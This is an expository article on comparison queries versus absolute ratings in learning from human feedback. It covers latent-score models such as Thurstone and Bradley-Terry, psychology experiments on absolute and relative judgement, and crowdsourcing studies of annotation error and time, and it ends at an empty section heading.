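# Comparison queries and absolute labels in learning from human feedback

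## Two ways to ask a person for a judgement

Machine-learning systems that have to match human tastes or standards learn them from people's answers to two basic kinds of question. A film service that tries to predict what a viewer will enjoy can ask whether the viewer liked a particular film, or how many stars out of five it deserves. It can also name two films and ask which was better. Likewise, a company testing a chatbot can show a judge one answer and ask whether it is acceptable, or show two answers to the same request and ask which is better.

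An *absolute query* asks about one item alone. The answer is a *label* if it puts the item in a class, such as liked or disliked, and a *rating* if it is a number on a scale. A *comparison query* asks which of two items is better, or has more of some quality. In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) use the film example and write both questions in terms of a hidden function f, whose value is how much the person likes a film. The label query is "f(x) ≥ 0?" and the comparison query is "f(x₁) ≥ f(x₂)?". If f is 10 for one film and 1,000 for another, both values are above zero, so both films get the label "liked", and only the comparison shows which one the person likes more. Comparisons are called *ordinal* data because they give only an order, and ratings are called *cardinal* data because they give amounts.

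The learner, the algorithm that asks the questions and draws conclusions from the answers, can have different aims. Kane and colleagues want a classifier, a rule that sorts new films into liked and disliked. A search engine needs a ranking. Sometimes only the top of the ranking matters, as in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), where the task is to find the best handful of items in a pool on a small budget. Other learners need a score for every item, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a *reward model* scores an AI system's outputs and the system learns to produce outputs with higher scores. Sorting the scores gives a ranking and picking a cut-off gives a classifier, but a ranking alone gives neither a classifier nor scores.

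### Latent scores

The same person may compare the same pair on two days and choose differently. Most models of human judgement account for this by assuming that a person's answers about an item depend on a *latent score*, which is an unobserved number, and on random noise. Economists call this number utility. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) traces the idea to a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu, which shows that if a person's preferences obey certain consistency rules, every option can be given a number so that the person always prefers the option with the higher number. Noise then accounts for the times when people break those rules.

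In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, used the inconsistency itself as the means of measurement. A judge who looks at a specimen of handwriting has an impression of how good it is. The impression varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value, and Thurstone defined the scale so that this variation follows a normal distribution. When the judge compares two specimens, the one that makes the better impression at that moment wins. The share of wins therefore depends on how far apart the two most common values lie, and from the share one can work back to the distance:

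S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the scale values of the two specimens. The quantity x₁₂ is the share of wins expressed in standard deviations of a normal curve (0 for a 50% share, about 1 for 84%). The σ terms are the spreads of the two impressions, and r is the correlation between them within one judgement. Thurstone described five cases of decreasing generality. In the last, Case V, all the spreads are equal and the impressions are uncorrelated. With the common spread as the unit, the formula becomes S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂, so a specimen that wins 76% of the time lies one unit above the other.

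The version that prevails in AI work uses a logistic curve in place of the normal one. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it in 1952, although Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, gives priority to Ernst Zermelo, who had published the same model in 1929 for chess tournaments. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that an item wins is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If a and b are the logarithms of the strengths of A and B, the same rule reads:

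P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

These logarithms are the latent scores of the *Bradley-Terry model*. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) write the chance of a win in both models as F((a − b)/σ), where σ is the amount of noise and F is either the normal or the logistic curve. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results on real data.

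Bradley illustrates fitting the model with a taste test in which tasters compared four variants of one product in pairs, 372 times in all. Variant 2 beat variant 1 in 112 of 140 tastings, or 80%. The fitted strengths for variants 1 to 4 were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14, which imply an 83% chance of that result in any one tasting. No taster compared variant 3 with variant 4, but the model gives variant 3 a 62% chance of winning because tasters had compared both with variants 1 and 2. This works only if the comparisons connect all the items. If the items had fallen into two groups with no comparisons between them, the data could not place one group relative to the other.

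The score can describe one person or a group. Thurstone's law originally applied to one observer who judges the same pair many times. To extend it to a group in which each member judges each pair once, Thurstone had to assume that the variation between people is also normal, and he thought this safe unless prejudice for or against some feature divides the group. AI researchers mostly treat the score as a group's. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explicitly assumes that every response has one true value, that each annotator sees that value through a personal bias, and that the randomness comes from which annotator happens to answer. Any latent score also rules out stable cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe an alternative that allows cycles, a function that takes both options at once and predicts the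 winner without scoring either. Such a function needs a great deal of data before its predictions become even roughly transitive.

### The missing zero point

Suppose a viewer's latent score is 2 for film A and 1 for film B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the viewer prefers A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so it stays the same if we add 5 to both, giving 7 and 6, or subtract 10 from both, giving −8 and −9. If zero is the border between films the viewer likes and dislikes, the first two pairs of scores describe someone who likes both films and the last describes someone who dislikes both. We cannot distinguish these viewers from their comparisons of A and B, however many we collect.

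Thurstone noted that "the origin of the psychological scale is arbitrary". Statisticians set it by convention, usually by making all the scores sum to zero or by setting one reference item at zero, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026). Neither convention depends on what the judge finds acceptable.

The unit is also a convention, since doubling every score along with the noise leaves each probability unchanged. Comparisons measure distance relative to the judges' inconsistency, so they can't determine the distance where there is no inconsistency. Bradley considers what would have happened if the tasters had always preferred variants 2 and 3 to variants 1 and 4. The best-fitting strengths for 1 and 4 would be zero, and the data would not determine how far below 2 and 3 they lie.

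Even a perfect ranking of a thousand films does not show which ones the person liked, so learning a classifier requires at least one absolute answer. One remedy is to collect that answer in the same query as the ranking. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask people to rank several items and then mark the last positive one, which gives both an order and a label for every item.

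### Two things called comparison

The word "comparison" covers two different tasks. In the first, a person compares two inputs on one quality. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) give a medical example in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*. A precise assessment of one patient's health may require invasive sensors or diagnostic surgery, but a doctor may find it fairly easy to judge which of two patients is in worse health. Any two patients can be compared this way, and all of them lie on one scale.

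In the second task, a person compares two outputs for the same input, such as two answers to one prompt. The preference data that developers use to train chatbots are of this kind. The judge rarely, if ever, has to compare outputs for different inputs, such as deciding whether a good poem is better than a good piece of tax advice.

Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, ran both tasks side by side. Their raters scored how well a caption fitted its image, compared two captioned images with different pictures, and compared two captions for one picture. Benavoli and Azzimonti draw a similar-looking line between "object preferences" and "label preferences", but it falls elsewhere: it depends on whether the model works from attributes of the options, such as the ingredients of a dish, or from attributes of the person who chooses, such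 as age and occupation. On that scheme RLHF belongs with the object preferences. (Their "label" is one of the options, and not an answer to an absolute query.)

When comparisons run across a whole pool of patients, the only number missing is the point on the common scale where "ill" begins. When judges compare only answers to the same prompt, one number is missing for every prompt. Adding 5 to the scores of all the answers to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the scores of all the answers to another would change none of the within-prompt comparisons. A reward model will still produce a score for any answer to any prompt, because it generalises from shared features of the text. But *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that score comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that the training comparisons connect. If judges compare code with code and never across domains, the data give no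 basis for comparing a score for code with a score for something else. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, accordingly advises against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute value and recommends checking how well the model predicts fresh comparisons. The difference between the tasks also means that an argument for comparisons based on sorting one large pool, as in the medical example, needs a separate justification before anyone applies it to chatbot preferences.

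### What an answer is worth

A type of question is better when its answers are easier to get, less often wrong, and more informative when correct. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues combine these in one ratio, the expected information gained from a query, in bits, divided by its expected cost, which can be seconds of a crowdworker's time or, in the medical case, the risk of surgery. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

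Errors quickly reduce the information in an answer. If both answers to a one-bit question are equally likely and the person errs 20% of the time in either direction, the answer carries about 0.28 bits. At a 10% error rate it carries about 0.53, so halving the errors is worth nearly as much as halving the price. Predictable answers also carry little information. When the learner is already 99% sure which film will win, even a perfect judge can add less than a tenth of a bit. The usefulness of comparisons therefore depends heavily on the choice of pairs, as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* points out. A few ratings place an item roughly, and comparisons are then most useful among items that the ratings cannot separate.

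Counting questions alone can mislead, because some types of question can take longer to answer than others. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tested three types on a task where the learner classifies words as positive or negative. They simulated the annotators from crowdsourced data and took the response times from a study with human participants. The learning was *active*, meaning the algorithm chose which words to ask about. The last column below shows the number of questions multiplied by the seconds each one took.

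| Question | Possible answers | Seconds per question | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 2 | 4.4 | 1,310 | about 95 minutes |
| Pick the most extreme of four words and label it | 8 | 6.5 | 468 | about 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the last positive one | 120 | 17.3 | 191 | about 55 minutes |

Ranking needs by far the fewest questions but takes slightly longer overall than picking one word. Theorists mostly count questions, so their results also need to be adjusted for the time each question takes. Xu and colleagues use *label complexity* for the number of labels a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, and *query complexity* for the number of labels and comparisons together. Label complexity captures most of the total time if a label takes fifty times as long as a comparison, but query complexity is the better measure if both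 take the same time.

Which answers count as errors depends on the learner's aim. Xu and colleagues treat the person as two *oracles*, learning theory's term for sources of answers, one for labels and one for comparisons, each with its own error rate. Since they want a classifier, they count a wrong comparison as an error only when the two items belong to different classes. If a viewer puts two well-liked films in the wrong order, the mistake doesn't count, though it would if the aim were a ranking.

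The error rate also depends on who is answering and what state they are in. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that demonstrations, in which the person performs the task for the learner to copy, give the learner more information than comparisons when the person is highly reliable, but that comparisons are the better choice when the person is less reliable. Because fatigue can change a person's reliability during a session, the survey suggests that switching question types partway through might help.

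### Why a number seems bound to win

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) rejects a simple argument that comparisons are never the better choice. The paper's example is an image search for the word "Internet". One version of the task asks how relevant an image is, from 0 to 100; the other shows two images and asks which is more relevant. The rating can take about a hundred values, so it can carry between six and seven bits, while the comparison can carry only one. Anyone who has two ratings can also sort them to get a comparison, but nobody can recover the two ratings from the comparison. The argument also uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which says that no operation on a set of data can add information about the thing the data measure. Sorting is such an operation, so it appears that a learner could always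 do at least as well with ratings as with comparisons.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only to comparisons derived from ratings. When a person compares two items directly, the result is a new measurement with its own noise. The argument therefore holds only if direct comparisons are no more accurate than those derived from ratings.

If two images differ in true relevance by 10 points, and a person's ratings scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 20, then the difference between two independent ratings has a standard deviation of about 28, and sorting by rating gives the right order 64% of the time. If the noise in a direct comparison were also 28, the two methods would be equally accurate and the argument would hold. If it were 10, the person would choose correctly 84% of the time, and the sorted ratings would be a poor substitute. Even then, the comparison might not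 be the better query, because ratings also give a position on the scale and a rough size for the gap, so the choice between them has to be tested empirically.

There are reasons to expect the noise to differ. Thurstone observed that a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, so the mood largely cancels when the judge compares them. In the formula, this makes r positive. At r = 0.5, the noise in the difference equals the spread of a single impression, down from 1.41 times that spread at r = 0. Thurstone also saw an opposite effect, in which a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, and he set r to zero for complicated material such as handwriting. People's habits in using a scale are a more persistent problem. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetic quality, found that annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged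 from 2.30 to 3.65. Such a habit doesn't affect a comparison between two items judged by the same person, but it causes errors when an analyst ranks one person's ratings against another's.

Shah and colleagues, however, found that direct comparisons contained fewer errors than comparisons derived from ratings in all seven of their crowdsourcing tasks. They derived each comparison from ratings by the same person, so differences in how people use the scale cannot explain the result. Their explanation is that people do not compare two things by scoring each one and checking which score is higher.

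## Psychology experiments on absolute and relative judgement

Some psychologists go further than Shah and colleagues and think that people score an item by comparing it with another. On this view, someone who rates essays one at a time compares each essay with the previous one, so an absolute query is also a comparison, but one in which nobody chose the second item. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with tones and lines, where the experimenter knows the right answer.

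### The ceiling on absolute judgement

In an *absolute identification* task, the experimenter picks a set of items that differ in only one respect, such as the pitch of a tone, and numbers them in order. On each trial the participant hears one tone, gives its number and usually then learns the correct number. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed the early results. In an experiment by Irwin Pollack, with tones between 100 and 8,000 hertz, listeners made no mistakes when the set had two or three tones, rarely made them with four, and made them frequently with five or more.

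Researchers usually measure performance by the information transmitted, meaning how much an answer reveals about which tone the listener heard. A listener who never errs transmits one bit with two equally likely tones, two bits with four and three bits with eight. As Pollack raised the number of tones from 2 to 14, the information transmitted rose, then levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to sorting the tones into about six classes without error. Spreading the tones over a much wider range hardly helped. A listener who identifies five high tones perfectly, and five low tones perfectly in a separate series, also cannot identify all ten when the experimenter combines them.

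The limit on absolute judgement was about 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for the saltiness of water and 3.25 for the position of a pointer between two marks. Miller's average over all the attributes was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories. Some musicians with absolute pitch are exceptions and can name 50 or 60 notes, which Miller said he could not explain.

The pointer experiment also tested whether a longer scale helps. In one version people could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and in another only with the positions that the experimenters used. People's answers transmitted about 3.25 bits in both versions, roughly half of the six to seven bits that the long scale can carry.

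People are far better at telling two items apart than at identifying items from a larger set. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) cites an experiment in which people almost never confused two neighbouring items when they were the only items in the set, but often confused the same two within a larger set. It also reports that people's estimates of magnitude are typically about a hundred times as variable as their judgements of whether two items differ. Miller listed relative judgement first among the ways to get around the limit on absolute judgement.

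An absolute answer that carries 2.5 bits still reveals more than any single comparison can, so the ceiling alone does not make a comparison the better query. With 60 items, one absolute answer narrows the choice to about ten. A finer scale will not narrow it further, but comparisons can still separate those ten.

### A model in which every judgement is relative

Most theories of the ceiling assume that people keep long-term memories of how loud or how long each item is, and that either these memories or the way people use them is unreliable. In the relative judgment model of Stewart and colleagues, the listener has no such memories and works out the answer from the previous tone and its feedback.

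Take ten evenly spaced tones. The last one was number 4, as the feedback confirmed, and the next is number 8. The listener hears that the new tone is about four steps higher and adds four to the last feedback, which gives 8. Two things can go wrong. Traces of earlier differences between tones leak into the current one, recent differences more than older ones. Turning a felt difference into a number is also noisy. Since the new tone was higher, the listener can rule out answers 1 to 4 and has to choose among the six that remain. The model gives the listener a fixed capacity for keeping these candidates apart, so the noise in the answer grows with their number. In symbols:

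Rₙ = Fₙ₋₁ + D/λ + ρZ

Rₙ is the answer on trial n before the listener settles on one of the available numbers, and Fₙ₋₁ is the feedback from the trial before. D is the felt difference, including leaks, and λ is the size of difference that the listener treats as one step. The last term is the noise, where ρ is the number of remaining candidates and Z is a random quantity whose spread is constant. With the values that best fit the paper's data, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.22 steps per candidate, or 1.3 steps with six candidates. If the last tone had been number 6, only four candidates would remain, and the standard deviation would be 0.9 steps.

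The ceiling follows from the last term. Doubling the number of tones roughly doubles the number of candidates on a typical trial, and with it the noise. The listener has more answers to choose from but chooses less precisely, so the information transmitted levels off. Moving the tones further apart doesn't help once they are easy to tell apart, because the noise comes from choosing a number, not from hearing the tone.

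The leaks account for a pattern of errors found in many experiments. Answers lean towards the previous item, which psychologists call *assimilation*, and away from the items before it, which they call *contrast*. Suppose the tones are 9, 3 and then 5. The jump from 9 to 3 is six steps down, and the jump from 3 to 5 is two steps up. If a tenth of the first jump leaks into the second, the second feels like 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 steps, and the answer comes out near 4.4 instead of 5, which is closer to the 3 and further from the 9.

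Stewart and colleagues tested the model on 120 students, who identified tones from sets of six, eight or ten. The students transmitted between 1.26 and 1.52 bits on average in every condition, and set size made no reliable difference. They rarely mistook the direction of a change. Only 1.2% of their answers were higher than the last feedback when the tone was lower, or lower when the tone was higher. Direction was easier to judge because many successive tones were far apart. Still, answering a comparison query requires only the direction, which the students judged almost without error while naming the tones poorly.

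In a second experiment, 19 students received false feedback on 5% of trials. When the feedback was one too high, the next answer rose by 0.57 on average, which is hard to explain if people consult a stable memory of each tone. The model predicts a rise of a full step, and Stewart and colleagues attribute the shortfall to some lingering memory of the tone before last. They also cite an experiment in which each loudness was played at random as a pure tone or a hiss. Switching between the two weakened the influence of the previous sound on the answer. Accuracy fell, though it should have improved if that influence were only a bias on an absolute judgement.

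People who rate essays or chatbot answers seldom find out the correct score. Without that feedback, the model uses the person's own last answer instead, so an error on one item carries over to the next. In a simulation with ten tones, removing feedback cut the information that answers carried about the current tone from 1.23 bits to 0.73, and raised the information they carried about the previous answer from 0.05 bits to 0.82.

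### Answers that follow the last answer

*Autocorrelation in category judgement* (Laming, 2023) measured this dependence in people. Four observers judged the loudness of ten tones, spaced 4 decibels apart, in three conditions of 3,000 trials each. In the first, they chose any number in proportion to the loudness, with one tone set at 100. In the second, they labelled the tones from 1 to 10 without feedback, and in the third they did the same with feedback. In every block of 100 trials, each tone followed every tone, including itself, exactly once. Laming could therefore take all the trials on which tone 7 followed tone 4, for example, and check whether the two answers rose and fell together. Because the tones are the same each time, independent judgements would give a correlation near zero.

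When a tone repeated and there was no feedback, the average correlation between successive answers ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 across the four observers. The first answer therefore accounted for 27% to 55% of the variation in the second (the square of the correlation). For the free estimates, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.91. They fell as successive tones got further apart, and feedback greatly reduced them.

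Laming concludes that people judge neither the tones nor the differences between them in absolute terms. On this account, the listener hears only whether a tone is louder than, softer than or about the same as the last one, and adjusts the last answer by an amount that varies more when the gap between the tones is larger. Repeated adjustments would eventually take the answers off the scale, so Laming assumes the listener also has an expectation about what answers are reasonable, which pulls them back.

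Laming extends the argument to examiners marking scripts and doctors reading screening images, whose standards could drift over a long series. The experiment tested neither group, and its four observers differed a good deal from one another. If standards do drift, comparisons are partly protected, for the same reason Thurstone gave for moods.

### Objections to the relative account

Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, found that the relative judgment model wrongly predicts low accuracy when the quietest tone follows the loudest, or the reverse. The model predicts this because the listener has to choose among nearly all the answers. The data do not show low accuracy in these cases, and in one set of line-length judgements, accuracy was highest after the largest jumps. More broadly, they objected that the model fits the averages but gets the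 details wrong.

Stewart (2007), in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied by checking three more data sets, and in those too, accuracy was higher after the largest jumps than after medium-sized ones. One reason is that the largest jumps end at the edge of the scale, where people can err in only one direction. When Stewart refitted the model to individual trials instead of averages, it predicted this advantage but underestimated its size. The fit improved when the listener could sometimes compare the current item with the one two trials back, if that item was much closer to it on the scale. Stewart acknowledged that a model that let the listener consult any earlier item would contain long-term memories, so the relative and absolute accounts are two ends of a continuum.

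Uneven spacing causes a similar difficulty, because a listener who knows only the size of a difference cannot tell how many places on the scale it covers. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative judgment and knowledge of the category structure*, accept that people then need long-term knowledge of how the categories are laid out, but deny that this knowledge has to link each magnitude directly to a label.

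Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, asked people to report the difference between each item and the last, a step that relative-judgement models assume people take mentally when they name an item. The three had been working on rival models, in which people compare each item with memories of the whole set. Sixteen students saw lines of eight lengths, one at a time, and reported how many sizes each line differed from the last, from 0 to 7. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The students were right only 35% of the time even when the line hadn't changed, and they did no better than chance on the larger jumps. Another group named the lines and, in a separate task, matched a line to one of eight on the screen. Their errors followed similar patterns in both tasks, which Guest and colleagues take as a sign that people naming a line also compare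 it with the whole set, held in memory.

Guest and colleagues allow that people might be able to use a difference they can't report. Laming thinks the jump task and the ordinary task aren't comparable. Another difference matters more for the choice between queries: the students had to state the size of a difference from memory, while people answering a comparison query give only its direction, often with both items in view. The result is mainly a reason not to ask people how much better one item is than another.

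In *Memory of relative magnitude judgments informs absolute identification*, Srivastava (2017) described the question as unanswered after three decades of work. Some models mix the two accounts. One that Guest and colleagues discuss fits the data on repeated items by assuming that people use the previous item as a reference point on 62.5% of trials. But both sides accept the ceiling and the sequence effects, and these are enough to make a single absolute judgement coarse and partly dependent on what came before.

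### Side by side and alone

These experiments treat a comparison as a more or less noisy measurement of a fixed quantity. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Christopher Hsee (1996) showed that putting items side by side can change the quantity itself. He asked students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and say how much they would pay. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries (*joint evaluation*), and others saw only one (*separate evaluation*). The table gives the average prices.

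| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both | $19 | $27 |
| Students who saw one | $24 | $20 |

Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number has little influence when they see the dictionary alone. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. When people compare the dictionary with one that has twice as many entries, they can easily judge the number, and it matters more to them than the cover.

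Every student in this experiment answered an absolute query, since a price is a rating. The reversal came from seeing a second dictionary. An annotator who rates two chatbot answers on the same screen is therefore also in joint evaluation, even if nobody asks which is better. In terms of latent scores, the dictionaries have one pair of scores when people see them together and another pair, in the opposite order, when people see them separately. Collecting more answers would reduce the noise in each pair, but the two pairs would still differ.

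Whether judgements made side by side or separately are the better guide depends on what the learner is for. The students who saw both dictionaries knew something useful about entry counts that the others did not. But a chatbot's user normally sees only one answer, and a difference that stands out when two answers are compared may not matter to them. Experiments on distracting features in AI judging address a related worry.

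A witness at a police line-up can make a relative judgement, by comparing the faces with each other, or an absolute one, by comparing each face with memory. *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition* (McAdoo and Gronlund, 2016) reports that many researchers believe showing all the faces at once encourages inappropriate choices, because it leads witnesses to make relative judgements. Some face will always look most like the culprit, even when the culprit is absent. *Eyewitness Identification Via Absolute Versus Relative Judgment Strategies* (Lindsay, Baldassari and Mah, 2019) reports experiments that challenge the claim that relative judgement leads witnesses to pick innocent people.

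### From tones and prices to long texts

Texts differ in many ways at once, and the ceiling rises with the number of attributes that vary. Miller describes an experiment with tones that varied in six respects, including pitch, loudness and duration. Listeners rated each attribute separately and transmitted 7.2 bits in all, enough to distinguish about 150 categories. This averages 1.2 bits per attribute, about half of what people manage for pitch or loudness alone. A marker who scores an essay separately for argument, evidence and style may likewise convey more information than a single overall mark could, though each judgement may be cruder. The experiments on tones cannot show how many levels of overall quality a reader can distinguish.

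Comparisons may lose some of their advantage when the items are long. Nobody can take in two ten-page reports at once, so the reader has to compare the second with a memory of the first. Studies reviewed by Stewart and colleagues found that memory for pitch fades within a short interval, and that hearing similar tones in between makes it worse. Memory may be less of a problem with reports, because a reader, unlike a listener, can take notes and turn back. Even so, the 1.2% error rate for judging the direction of a change in pitch is very weak evidence of how often people pick the wrong report.

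Sequence effects are more likely to carry over, because examiners and annotators also work through long series, usually without feedback. Longer pauses may not remove these effects. In studies that Guest and colleagues cite, lengthening the gap between trials left assimilation unchanged and seemed to strengthen contrast. Those studies used simple items, however, and a person who spends ten minutes reading an essay may have a weaker impression of the previous one.

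Hsee's reversal needs only an attribute that people find hard to judge in isolation, and texts have many of those. A reader may not notice that an explanation skips a step until they read a second explanation that includes it. The comparison may also make the reader care about a difference in length that they would otherwise have overlooked. Hypothetical prices for dictionaries do not show which effect is larger for texts, which probably depends on the kind of text and how much the reader already knows.

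## Annotation and marking studies that measured error and time

Judging tones and imaginary dictionaries is very different from the work of annotators and examiners. In some studies closer to that work, people rate a set of items in one version of the task and compare the same items in another, and researchers measure the errors and the time.

### Seven crowdsourcing tasks

Shah and colleagues ran their seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 workers per task and randomly assigned each worker to a version that asked for either numbers or comparisons. Five tasks had known answers: the fraction of a box that a circle filled, the ages of people in photographs, the distances between American cities, the number of misspelled words in a paragraph, and the pitch of a piano note. In the other two, workers judged advertising taglines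 and the relevance of image search results.

The researchers derived comparisons from each worker's ratings by checking which of two consecutive items the worker had rated higher. A tie counted as half an error. Taglines and search results have no right answer, so for those tasks "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other.

| Task | Error in direct comparisons | Error in comparisons derived from ratings |
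|---|---|---|
| Circles | 6% | 17% |
| Ages | 13% | 17% |
| Distances | 17% | 20% |
| Piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Search results | 31% | 35% |
| Spelling | 40% | 42% |
| Taglines | 44% | 42% |

In the 2015 version of the work, direct comparisons had fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, all except taglines. In 2014, Shah and colleagues had reported an advantage in all seven. Their reported advantage for distances was also much larger in 2014, with an error of 46% in the derived comparisons.

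Guessing would give a 50% error rate in every row, so people did little better than chance in the last two rows, whichever question they were asked. At a 40% error rate, an answer to a yes-or-no question carries about 0.03 bits. Comparisons helped most with circles and piano notes, where people could see or hear the difference but had trouble putting a number on it, and least with spelling, where the worker has to count the mistakes in each paragraph for either kind of question.

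Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, tested six of the tasks, leaving out circles. They measured how much each pair's share of wins differed between the direct and the derived comparisons, then shuffled the answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone produced a difference as large. With the six tasks pooled, this happened about 3 times in 1,000 (p = 0.003). When each task was tested separately, only the age task showed a clear difference (p = 0.001), and the p-values for the others ranged from 0.08 to 0.75.

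The pooled result shows that people do not compare items by rating each one and subtracting. It does not show that comparing is more accurate, because the test detects a difference in either direction. The high p-values do not show that the two methods are equivalent either, since several tasks had only 200 to 300 answers per version. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the methods differ more on subjective tasks, in which they include ages, search results and taglines. This suggestion is based on three tasks of each kind, and on p-values that also depend on how much data each task had.

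### Reading the times correctly

The comparison version was faster in all seven tasks. In the age task, the median worker finished in 31 seconds when comparing and 70 seconds when rating. Shah and colleagues conclude that ratings typically take much longer. But the comparison version had half as many questions because it showed the same items in pairs, so a worker with ten photographs gave either ten ratings or five comparisons. The counts that Rastogi and colleagues report are consistent with this. The age task produced 225 direct comparisons and 275 derived ones, which fits 45 and 55 workers with five each. Dividing the median times for the age task by the number of answers gives about 6 seconds per comparison and 7 seconds per rating.

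| Task | Items | Total, comparing | Total, rating | Per comparison | Per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 25 | 98 s | 181 s | about 8 s | 7 s |
| Ages | 10 | 31 s | 70 s | 6 s | 7 s |
| Distances | 16 | 84 s | 144 s | 11 s | 9 s |
| Piano notes | 10 | 66 s | 134 s | 13 s | 13 s |
| Search results | 20 | 105 s | 185 s | 11 s | 9 s |
| Spelling | 8 | 316 s | 525 s | 79 s | 66 s |
| Taglines | 10 | 251 s | 342 s | 50 s | 34 s |

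(The figure for circles assumes 12 comparisons, since 25 circles make 12 pairs with one left over.)

A comparison took about as long as a rating, except for spelling and taglines, where there was more to read and it took noticeably longer. Ordering one particular pair by direct comparison takes 44% to 73% as long as rating both items, and is usually more accurate. But ratings can be reused. Rating ten photographs orders all 45 possible pairs, while five comparisons order only five pairs and any others that follow from them.

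A fairer test is therefore how well each kind of data recovers the whole set of scores. For the three tasks that suited this test, Shah and colleagues drew five workers at random from each version and estimated a score for every item, either by averaging the ratings or by fitting Thurstone's model to the comparisons. They repeated this 100 times. The ranking columns below show the approximate share of all pairs that the estimated scores put in the right order, converted from the measure they used, Kendall's tau.

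| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Pairs in order, comparisons | Pairs in order, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.358 | 0.350 | 64% | 56% |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 77% | 54% |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 76% | 65% |

Comparisons gave the better ranking in all three tasks, even though each worker had given half as many answers in roughly half the time. The scores estimated from comparisons were also closer to the true scores in two tasks and about as close in the third. The way the researchers measured error helped the comparisons here, because they first rescaled the true and estimated scores to the same range, from −1 to 1. This supplied the zero point and the unit, which comparisons alone cannot provide.

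The result for distances is also hard to reconcile with the earlier table. One worker's ratings put about 80% of the tested pairs in the right order, but the average of five workers' ratings put only 54% in the right order. A few wild guesses could have distorted the averages. It may also matter that the single-worker error for distance ratings changed from 46% in the 2014 version to 20% in the 2015 version, while the five-worker results stayed the same. The five-worker result is much closer to the 2014 single-worker result than to the 2015 one.

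### Guessing the price of a night's stay

Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Regression with Comparisons*, timed each query rather than relying on a count of questions. They showed Mechanical Turk workers descriptions of AirBnB listings in Seattle. Some workers estimated the nightly price of one listing, and others chose the more expensive of two. The training data contained five estimates for each of 357 listings and two workers' answers for each of 1,841 random pairs.

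Direct comparisons disagreed with the real prices 31.3% of the time, and comparisons derived by subtracting one estimate from another did so 41.3% of the time. At those error rates, a direct comparison gives about 0.10 bits of information about which listing costs more, and a derived one gives about 0.02. The average comparison took 64 seconds and the average estimate 63, which matches the pattern in Shah and colleagues' data. A derived comparison therefore takes about twice as long as a direct one, because it needs two estimates. If those estimates came from different workers, some of the errors may reflect differences in how high people guess.

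Xu and colleagues also found that 16.4% of direct comparisons and 29.5% of derived ones departed from the majority view of the same pair. These figures exaggerate the gap because only two workers compared each pair directly, and when they disagreed, the "majority" still included one of them. If every worker picked the less popular listing 21% of the time, two workers per pair would produce a figure of about 16.4%. The derived figure is much less distorted because five estimates of each listing yield up to 25 derived comparisons per pair. A gap of roughly 21% against 30% is still substantial.

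The researchers then trained programs to predict prices from ten features, such as the number of bedrooms and the review score. One kind of program predicts a listing's price from the prices of the most similar listings. A version trained on both estimates and comparisons beat the best version trained on estimates alone, for the same total worker time. The improvement was marked when the target was the real price, and smaller when it was the price that workers would guess. Linear predictors also did better with both kinds of data, but the benefit levelled off after about 50 comparisons, which Xu and colleagues attributed to the small number of features.

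None of these programs learned from comparisons alone. Workers' estimates were on average $25 below the real prices. More comparisons or estimates would not have revealed this gap without some real prices to check them against.

### Words and translations

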